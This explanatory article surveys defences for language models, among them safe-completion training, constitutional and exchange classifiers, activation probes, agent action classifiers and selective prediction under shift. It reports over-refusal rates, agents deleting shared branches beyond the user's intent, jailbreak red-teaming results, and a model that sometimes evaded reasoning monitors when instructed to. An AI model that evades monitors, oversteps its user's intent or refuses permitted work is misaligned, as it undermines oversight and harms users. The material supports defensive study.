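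No clinician reviewed any cases in the case study, which is its biggest weakness. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, regardless of how many cases they received or how difficult the cases were. The last column of the table partly makes up for this by giving the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each agent would still qualify. If real clinicians were right on 75% of the escalated audits, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not.

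The assumed reviewer accuracy of 90% also meant that no combination in the study could do better than 90%. To reach a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of its cases to review, so automation would save clinicians almost no time. A target of 76% allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong, which many hospitals would reject.

READY can also use measured review results, and it requires a new test when the agent or the kind of case changes. For a company with real reviewers, the most useful next step is probably to measure their accuracy on the escalated cases. Their accuracy on ordinary cases would be a poor substitute, just as a fallback model's average error rate is a poor substitute for its error rate on escalated cases.

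### What does EU law require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. For most remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

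These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments agreed that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts. Article 14 sets no minimum accuracy for reviewers and no limit on their workload, so a company has to work out how many reviewers it needs and how many errors they catch.

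## How does this compare with safety training and output filtering?

Human review costs too much to be the main defence for a system that handles millions of requests, so most of the protection has to be automatic. A developer can reject risky inputs, train safe behaviour into the answering model (built-in mitigation), or check what the model produces (output filtering).

| | Rejecting the input | Built-in mitigation | Output filter |
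|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | the request, sometimes the model's activations | the request and the model's own reasoning | the answer or planned action, ideally with the request |
| When it acts | before generation | during generation | during or after generation, or before an action runs |
| Cost and delay | a short check of every request, but no cost for answers it prevents | expensive training, little extra per request | about 1% to 24% more computation in Anthropic's systems, plus a delay if the answer has to wait |
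| Can the answering model influence it? | no, if it uses only the text of the request | yes, because the model is the defence | yes, through the wording of the answer |
| Typical misses | innocent-looking requests that lead to bad answers | requests that disguise their purpose | answers that look harmless, and harm done before the alarm |
| Typical false positives | sensitive questions the model would have handled well | harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones | legitimate technical answers |

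A rejector or a filter can only stop something or let it through. Built-in mitigation can also change the answer, for instance by leaving out a dangerous detail.

### Training a model to answer safely

Refusal training leaves a model two options, to answer in full or to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 twice for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic compound, changing only the wording. o3 answered fully when the prompt read like an engineering exercise and refused when the prompt sounded slightly more suspicious. The information was equally dangerous both times, so the refusal depended on the wording.

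This is a particular problem for dual-use subjects, where a general explanation may be harmless and a detailed one dangerous. OpenAI's alternative, which it calls safe completions, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model first learns to choose between three kinds of response: a full answer, general information without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by

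$$r = h \times s,$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Some invented scores for one dual-use request show the effect:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General answer with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

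Because the scores are multiplied, a seriously unsafe answer scores low however helpful it is. A bare refusal also scores low, so training encourages the model to offer whatever useful help it can safely give.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The versions differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its safe responses to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale, because it explained risks or offered alternatives where the other version only refused. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

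Human reviewers, who did not have OpenAI's policy to refer to, broadly agreed. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

The remaining failures also seem less serious. On prompts about biological risks, an automatic grader judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained on safe completions. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may explain only part of the drop.

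The results were more mixed for GPT-5's faster chat model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model gave fewer unsafe answers about illegal activity than GPT-4o, and attributes this to safe completions. But the new model did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers considered its sexual exploitation failures low in severity.

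Training has since become harder to get around, at least in OpenAI's own tests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, so a refusal can depend on information that the request itself may not reveal.

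OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. However, 8.5% of the cyber jailbreaks still got past the training, and OpenAI relies on separate classifiers as a further layer.

### Filters that read the request and the answer

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry and block help with buying restricted chemicals. Another language model uses these rules to write example requests and answers for training the classifiers. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

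Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of these classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Adding them raised the refusal rate from 14% to over 95% on jailbreak attempts that the classifiers had not been trained on. It also caused the system to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23.7%.

The output classifier updates its estimate with every token and stops the answer when the estimate crosses a threshold. Stopping it in time also depends on the surrounding software. In an earlier test, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a long paragraph, after the classifier had flagged the answer.

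The first version checked the request and the answer separately, which attackers could exploit because an answer's meaning can depend on the question. "The second one, twice a day" could be advice about toothpaste or about a poison. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It checks the request first and then keeps checking as the model writes.

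#### How the cheap first check works

An exchange classifier uses more compute because a fairly large model has to process everything. To reduce the compute needed, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes on only those it flags as suspicious, so in effect it has its own reject option. Many false positives are acceptable at this stage because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal.

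Suppose the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the small one costs a third of that. If the small classifier passes on 10% of exchanges, the average cost is

$$0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43,$$

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Making the first check cheaper therefore saves the most.

The final version does this with a probe on the answering model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters uses about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, which reduces the average compute in the example to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure.

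Out of a million exchanges, the large classifier would then check about 55,000, and the system would block about 500. The system decides which of those 55,000 to block by combining the probe's score with the large classifier's. When each was used alone, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the large classifier did, so it would have been a worse choice as the only safeguard.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces the use of first checks that take little compute to 2001 work on object detection. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first tier is a fast classifier that detects whether content is about biology. A topic check is simpler, but it sends everything about biology to the second tier, including a student's homework.

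#### How strong is the evidence for the new version?

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got detailed answers to more than five of the forbidden test questions.

| Version | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
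| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is clear. The ranking by robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. Even if the final version were no more robust than the first in the table, it would have had about a 12% chance of showing at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The three newer versions together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first version's rate, which is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps. However, the versions protected different models, and the test questions and payments also changed.

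No attacker in the programme found a universal jailbreak (one method that worked on all the test questions) for the final version. Experts outside the programme did find some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to computation if used to protect Opus 4.0. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when compared with the newer implementation of separate checks in the table.

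### Is it better to check before or after the answer?

A check before generation saves more computation when it rejects more requests. Suppose generating an answer takes 100 units of computation and a check takes 1. For 1,000 requests, generating and checking every answer takes 101,000 units. A check before generation that rejects 30% of requests reduces this to 71,000, not counting the resources used to handle the rejected requests elsewhere. If it rejects only 0.05%, the total is 100,950 and the saving is negligible.

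When a model often gets things wrong, predicting its errors before it answers can take much less compute than running a probe during generation. For misuse, which is rare, the probe takes almost as little compute.

Early prediction is harder to manipulate when the danger is a persuasive wrong answer. But in misuse, the danger comes from the user, who controls every word of the request. To get past an output filter as well, the user has to make the model produce an answer that is useful to them but looks harmless to the filter.

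This extra condition tends to make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks of this kind on Claude Opus 4, using graduate-level science questions with known answers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers may find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

Filters that read a model's reasoning have another weakness, because the answering model can influence what they read. OpenAI found that Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has not seen this develop into hidden messages in ordinary text, and Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. Still, filters that rely on candid reasoning may become less effective as models improve.

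An output filter's main advantage is that it can read the model's answer and so tell which ambiguous requests led to dangerous output. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks became detectable only once the model had started to respond. Reading the answer also helps catch wrong answers, since the predictors in PredictaBoard, which didn't read it, could accept few questions at high accuracy.

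### Does an alarm come early enough?

A filter that runs during generation can identify bad answers perfectly but still act too late. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) distinguish classification, which decides whether a finished answer contains a failure, from detection, which raises an alarm while the failure is happening, and early warning, which raises one before it starts.

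They tested this on repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same passage until it reaches its length limit. The start of a loop is fairly easy to mark, so they could measure how far before or after it each alarm came. They trained probes on three open models and set each threshold so that about 5% of normal answers would trigger a false alarm.

| | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
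| AUROC for whole answers | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Loops that triggered an alarm | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| First alarm came before the loop | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Same figure for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median time of first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

All three probes have a nearly perfect AUROC. But the probe on Mistral usually gives no warning before a loop starts, so it could only cut the loop short. A trivial rule that flags any answer that reaches the length limit also had an AUROC of about 0.999, even though it can never give a warning.

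A designer who picks a monitor by AUROC may therefore pick the wrong one. Across 27 probes, AUROC was only weakly related to how much of the text just before a loop each probe flagged (a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). Measuring early flags directly on separate validation data was a far better predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. Warnings were also less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where the share of alarms that came early, among loops that triggered one, fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

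De Negri and colleagues have not yet tested their method on harmful content, which may behave differently from loops because a dangerous instruction may take only one sentence, while a loop can develop gradually. For harmful content, they suggest fixing the share of missed failures in advance instead of the share of false alarms, because a miss can do more harm than a false alarm.

How much warning a system needs depends on what happens to the output. A late alarm does no harm if software holds back a written answer until the check is complete, but if the user reads the answer as it appears, every token before the alarm has already reached them.

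### Why agents need a check before they act

An agent's actions can't always be undone. Once it has deleted a database or published a private file, an alarm can only limit further damage, so the check has to come after the agent chooses an action and before the action runs.

Rejecting the user's request is often no substitute for checking the agent's actions, because the request may be harmless. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, but the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server, which nobody could have predicted from the request.

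Auto mode allows routine actions, such as reading files. Any other action goes to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same evidence, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%.

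The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. In tests on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate with the second stage could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

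The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and found that including them, together with the results of earlier commands, made the classifier worse. Designers can therefore make an output filter hard for the answering model to influence by carefully choosing what the filter reads.

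False positives are also less disruptive here than in a chat, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can try a safer action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user, or stops if no user is available.

### What can a verified checker guarantee?

Designers can check some requirements more reliably with a conventional program than with a classifier. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses an earlier study in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks. A conventional program then simulated each plan and checked whether every move followed the rules and the blocks ended up in the right place. If the program is correct, a robot that carries out only approved plans will never carry out an invalid one, however often the language model makes mistakes.

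The study also used GPT-4 itself as the checker. Of 100 plans, 45 were invalid, and GPT-4 accepted 38 of them. It also rejected one of the 55 valid plans. Of the 92 plans it accepted, 41% were invalid, hardly better than the 45% without any check. GPT-4 is an old model and a current one would do better, but it still wouldn't provide the program's guarantee, which doesn't depend on an error rate.

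The guarantee also holds when the inputs change. A program that compares a payment with a £500 limit gives the right result for any payment, including one an attacker has arranged. A statistical guarantee, such as the one conformal risk control provides, holds only if future cases resemble the calibration data.

Samani and Atkeson describe three kinds of verified mechanism. A validator approves or rejects a plan before use. A filter such as a "shield" changes an unsafe action as the system carries it out, for instance by limiting how far a robot arm moves. A runtime monitor watches the running system and hands control to a safe fallback when the system gets close to a violation.

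Each guarantee has limits. A validator checks only the requirements written into it, so the payment check would approve sending £400 to a fraudster. A filter can block only the violations that its model of the world can predict. A runtime monitor has to switch to the fallback early enough for it to work, and repetition loops pose the same timing problem.

Many safety requirements can't be written as exact rules. No program can verify that an answer about virology is harmless or that a user would have approved of an action. A statistical check is the best available safeguard in these cases, and the designer can only limit how often it fails. For example, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's "hard deny" rules, under which the classifier should never approve sending secrets outside the company, whatever the user asks. But the classifier may fail to detect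 that an action would send them. Cutting off the agent's network access would provide a much stronger guarantee, though it would also block legitimate work.

### How much do extra layers help?

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. But layers can share weak spots, just as a main model and its fallback can. If the second and third layers each miss half of what reaches them, the share is

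$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025,$$

or 2.5%. Out of 10,000 dangerous cases, 250 get through instead of 10.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal this. In the second calculation, the first layer passes 1,000 cases to the second, which misses 500. If the second layer would also have missed 500 of the other 9,000, its miss rate over all 10,000 cases would still be 10%.

An experiment by Anthropic shows how large the effect can be in practice. The company hired 1,053 testers to use Claude Code and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. It then gave the same commands to auto mode. From the published results, we can work out how often both failed:

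| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Adding such a tester as a second layer would have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people with more to lose might be more careful. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

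Layers work best when they use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the activation probe and the large classifier were less closely related than those of two ordinary classifiers. On a set of recorded jailbreaks, the probe and the large classifier together stopped more attacks than the two ordinary classifiers did, although the probe takes far less compute. For the same reason, a second language model that reads the same text as the first is likely to add less than a designer would expect.

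False positives also add up across layers. Three layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block up to 3%. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks can interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Which defence suits which failure?

Rejection before generation is best suited to wrong answers, because they are common enough to learn from and users rarely try to cause them. It also saves the most computation in this case, since a system may need to reject many inputs. A confidence score on the finished answer can then catch some errors that the first check could not predict. Training a model to give safe completions does little to prevent wrong answers, because it teaches the model which answers are dangerous, not which are wrong.

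Safe completions and an exchange classifier are a better primary defense against misuse than rejecting the input. Safe-completion training preserves the useful part of an answer, and the classifier still works when a jailbreak defeats the training. Rejecting the input makes sense as an additional layer where a model's abilities are themselves dangerous, as with Claude Fable's fallback in biology.

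Actions that could cause harm need a check immediately before they run. Designers should use a verified checker for every requirement they can state exactly, such as a spending limit, and a classifier for the rest. They should reserve human approval for the few actions with the highest stakes, because people who approve hundreds of routine requests tend to stop reading them.

These recommendations rest on separate experiments with different models, requests and attackers. Sharma and colleagues compared a model with and without classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers with one another, and Yuan and colleagues compared two kinds of training. None of them compared a request-only rejector, safe completions and an exchange classifier on the same model. A fair test would set all three to refuse the same share of harmless requests, then measure the harm that gets through, the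 help that legitimate users lose and the computation each defence needs.

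## When does the failure predictor itself fail?

A real rejector accepts some inputs that the model gets wrong and rejects some that the model would have got right. If the model is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, an ideal rejector, which accepts those inputs first, gives perfect accuracy at any coverage up to $a$. At a higher coverage $c$, it must also accept some inputs that the model gets wrong, and accuracy falls to $a/c$.

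*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real rejectors fall short of this ideal. In the ten-question example, the gap was 14 percentage points at 70% coverage and zero at 40%.

### Where the gap comes from

Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

$$\text{gap} \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{ranking}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{other}}.$$

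| Term | Meaning | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | the input does not determine the right answer, or the label is wrong | several labels per case, cleaner data |
| Model | the model makes errors that a better one would avoid | a larger or better trained model |
| Ranking | the score puts inputs in the wrong order | a score that uses more information |
| Sample | the test set is small, so measurements vary by chance | more test cases |
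| Other | incomplete training, tied scores, distribution shift | better training, finer scores, data from the new setting |

Part of the gap can't be closed, so zero is the wrong target for a designer. Suppose 100 smudged digits are each equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, and a model gets 50 of them right. At 50% coverage, the ideal rejector accepts exactly those 50, but picking them out requires knowing the true labels. With any real rejector, the model will be wrong on about half of the accepted digits.

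Ranking error is avoidable in principle. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its inputs and a 60% chance on the rest, a perfect ranking gives 90% accuracy at 50% coverage. A score that orders the inputs at random gives 75%, so the ranking error is 15 points.

Rabanser and Papernot tested their account mainly on images, with a smaller experiment on language models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap for Google's Gemma 3 4B averaged 10.7 points over all levels of coverage. It was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of questions and 31.6 on the noisiest quarter. The larger Gemma 3 12B had an average gap of 8.2 points. The researchers sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on the answers, so the noisiest quarter may include questions that are hard but not noisy.

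The terms also affect one another. A better model usually produces better confidence scores, which reduces the ranking error. The breakdown can help a designer choose what to try first, but it doesn't measure exactly how much each cause contributes.

### Why rescaling confidence does not repair a wrong ranking

Recalibration usually leaves the order of the answers unchanged, as it did for Qwen3-14B. A wrong answer that had the highest score then keeps it, so any threshold that accepts a right answer also accepts the wrong one.

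Temperature scaling, the most common form of recalibration, is a partial exception. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before the softmax layer turns them into probabilities. With three or more answers, this can occasionally change which of two inputs has the higher confidence score. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has two equally weak rivals to the top answer, and another has a single close rival. Dividing the raw scores by three changes the first input's confidence from 0.576 to 0.411 and the second's from 0.512 to 0.428, so the second ranks higher. Such swaps require unusual combinations of scores. In the experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged.

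A designer has to add information to repair the ranking. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, because the networks tend to disagree on inputs that any one of them might get wrong. Averaging also helped with Gemma 3 4B. However, this method requires training and running five models.

A simple way to test a confidence score for ranking errors is to train a second model to predict the first model's mistakes from the first model's internal features. If the second model predicts them better than the confidence score does, the score leaves out useful information. The second model added almost nothing on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, but it added a good deal on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 types of car. A failure to improve on the confidence score is less conclusive, since the second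 model may be too weak.

### How a certified threshold stops working

A certificate for a threshold holds only for inputs like those in the calibration data. Suppose a company has a system that answers questions about its products. Reviewers find 80 errors among 1,000 accepted answers. The observed error rate is 8%, and the 95% upper bound is about 9.6%, so the company certifies an error rate below 10%.

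The company then launches a new product. The system has learned little about it, but its confidence stays high, and 40% of its accepted answers about the product are wrong. Its answers about older products are as good as before.

| Share of accepted answers about the new product | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 6.25% | 10% |
| 30% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 24% |

The system breaks its limit once more than one accepted answer in 16 is about the new product. A calibration set ten times as large would not have prevented this, because it still would have contained no questions about that product. The threshold would have worked if the system had become less confident when answering those questions. The reject option therefore depends on confidence falling far enough on unfamiliar inputs.

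#### An early demonstration

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) showed in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that failure predictors often fail on questions from unfamiliar sources. They trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages. They then tested it on an equal mix of questions like those in its training data and questions from another source, such as news articles or web search results. The model answered 81% of the familiar questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the source.

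The model was less confident on unfamiliar questions, but still overconfident. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones, so no single confidence threshold is right for both.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a separate predictor of the model's errors, using the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained one version only on familiar questions. They trained another on 1,600 unfamiliar questions as well, which came from a different source than the unfamiliar ones in the test.

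| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 48% | 21% |
| Predictor, familiar questions only | 54% | 27% |
| Predictor, familiar and unfamiliar questions | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking | 75% | 67% |

Training the failure predictor on some unfamiliar questions helped, even though they were not the ones the system would later face. It helped most when the training questions and the later ones came from similar sources, such as two sets that both used text from web searches. No other source helped much with questions that required combining several facts. Strict grading also made the results look somewhat worse than they were. Of 100 confident errors checked for one pair of sources, 62 were acceptable answers or differed only slightly from the expected wording.

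Rejecting every unfamiliar question would have been too cautious, since the model correctly answered 40% to 50% of the questions from most other sources. The predictor had almost no advantage when the questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar. The main difficulty was comparing the two kinds, and a deployed system usually receives both.

#### Does this still happen with language models?

Newer models have the same problem, to very different degrees. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested small language models that identify names in financial text. On familiar text, 34.3% of sentences contained an error, and answering only the 40% with the highest confidence cut this to below 2%. On somewhat different text, the error rate was 58.8%, and a strict threshold reduced it to 15–25%. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and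 no confidence signal separated out a usefully large group of correct ones.

A reject option can't make up for a model that is wrong on almost every input, because few of its predictions are worth accepting. The remedy is to train the model on data from the new setting.

Even a predictor built for abstention can fail on new questions. Terven and colleagues found this when they tested their trained selector without refitting it, and they note that their calibration offers no finite-sample guarantee when the questions change. PredictaBoard's assessors also did worse on unfamiliar questions.

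Thresholds sometimes transfer well to new data. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one test of long factual answers and applied them to another. The error rates were somewhat worse than on the original test but stayed broadly close to their targets, especially the strict ones. The thresholds may have held up because both tests measure the accuracy of long factual texts. A designer can't assume that thresholds will transfer, but can check before launch by leaving one whole type of input out of calibration and measuring the error rate on it.

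### What monitoring and recalibration can restore

An operator can look for shift without knowing any right answers by using statistical tests to compare recent inputs with the calibration data. But these tests miss changes in the right answers themselves. If a tax rate changes, users may ask the same questions as before while the system's old answers become wrong. The tests can also flag harmless changes, such as users writing longer messages.

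Checking a random sample of accepted answers is more reliable. In the example above, the company could grade 200 of them and investigate if it found 28 or more errors. A system exactly at the 10% limit would trigger an investigation about 4% of the time, while one with an error rate of 17.6% would trigger it about 93% of the time. The sample has to come from the accepted answers because a company that grades only the cases it escalates to reviewers learns nothing about the errors its threshold lets through, however many labels it collects.

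Once the operator knows that something has changed, it has several options:

- Reweighting counts some calibration cases more than others so that the set resembles current traffic. If 30% of questions but only 3% of calibration cases concern a new product, each of those cases counts ten times as much as before. This fails if the calibration set has no such cases, and it gives unreliable results if it has only a few.
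- Recalibration sets a new threshold on freshly graded cases. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, report that this restored their guarantees after a change in the prompts.
- Retraining improves the model itself. When Kamath and colleagues had examples of exactly the new kind of question, training the question-answering model on them worked better than using them to train the error predictor.

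Recalibration restores the error limit but not the coverage. If the score ranks the new inputs badly, the only threshold that meets the limit may reject nearly everything. Salem and colleagues saw this on the difficult MMLU-Pro questions, where some of their systems answered nothing. Recalibration also has to wait until the operator notices that the inputs have changed. In the meantime, the certificate is wrong and users have no way of knowing.

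### How rejection can widen gaps between groups

A system can meet its overall error limit and still have a high error rate for one group of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found that rejecting uncertain cases raised average accuracy on five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-served group often rose least and sometimes fell.

In one of the datasets, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients matter most, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

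Rejection can make things worse when the model is wrong on most cases in a group. A case's margin is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the cases with margins near zero and keeps those at both extremes. The remaining answers are therefore mostly right if most of the group's margins are positive, and mostly confident errors if most are negative.

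Suppose the margins of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, one centred above zero and one slightly below:

| | Everyone | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy with no rejections | 80% | 84% | 40% |
| Cases accepted | 5,038 | 4,705 | 333 |
| Accuracy on accepted cases | 91% | 96% | 32% |

The reject option raises average accuracy by 11 points but lowers accuracy in the smaller group from 40% to 32%. The system also rejects 67% of the smaller group's cases, compared with 48% in the larger group. For a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, the paper proves that raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and decreases it if accuracy starts below 50%.

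Results on real datasets vary. When a system identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, its accuracy in the worst group fell as it rejected more inputs. In MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy improved in every group, but unequally. When the model answered only half the inputs, accuracy had risen from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

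#### Two proposed remedies

The paper's remedy is to make the model equally accurate across groups before adding a threshold. The model is trained to minimize the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. Rejection then improved accuracy in every group at similar rates, although small gaps remained on two datasets. This method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, which many datasets don't record.

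Salem and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each group. In their tests, a single threshold for all groups exceeded the error limit within groups in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. Their method arranges groups in a tree, for example by subject and then by difficulty, and certifies a threshold for each branch. If a question doesn't qualify under its narrowest group, the system tries the broader groups above it.

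On a set of school science questions, this produced no violations in 500 trials for two of the three models tested. Coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points, partly because there is less data per group. Certifying an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 accepted cases without an error. If five groups share the same 5% allowance for chance failures, each needs at least 44 such cases, which small groups may never have.

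Even with a separate threshold for each group, some groups can get worse service. A strict threshold can protect a group from wrong answers by rejecting almost everyone in it. If rejected users get a slow review or a refusal, they are worse off even though the error rates look fair. Designers should therefore report coverage as well as accuracy for each group.

### What changes when someone attacks the rejector

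Shifts in ordinary use are accidental, but an attacker causes them on purpose. The attacker may try to make a harmful input look safe so that the system accepts it, or to trigger so many false alarms that the system becomes useless or its human reviewers fall behind. The second attack can help the first, because an operator facing too many false alarms may loosen the threshold, which lets more harmful inputs through.

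Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting these inputs is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it may seem.

Suppose a detector handles changes up to a distance $\epsilon$. It classifies the original input correctly, and for every altered version within that distance it either gives the right label or rejects. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never needs to reject and is right for all changes up to $\epsilon/2$:

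1. Run the detector on the altered input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one for an input that the detector accepts.
3. Use the label of that input.

The search always succeeds because the detector accepts the original input, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one. Any input the search finds is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one, so it is within $\epsilon$ of the original, where every label the detector gives is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

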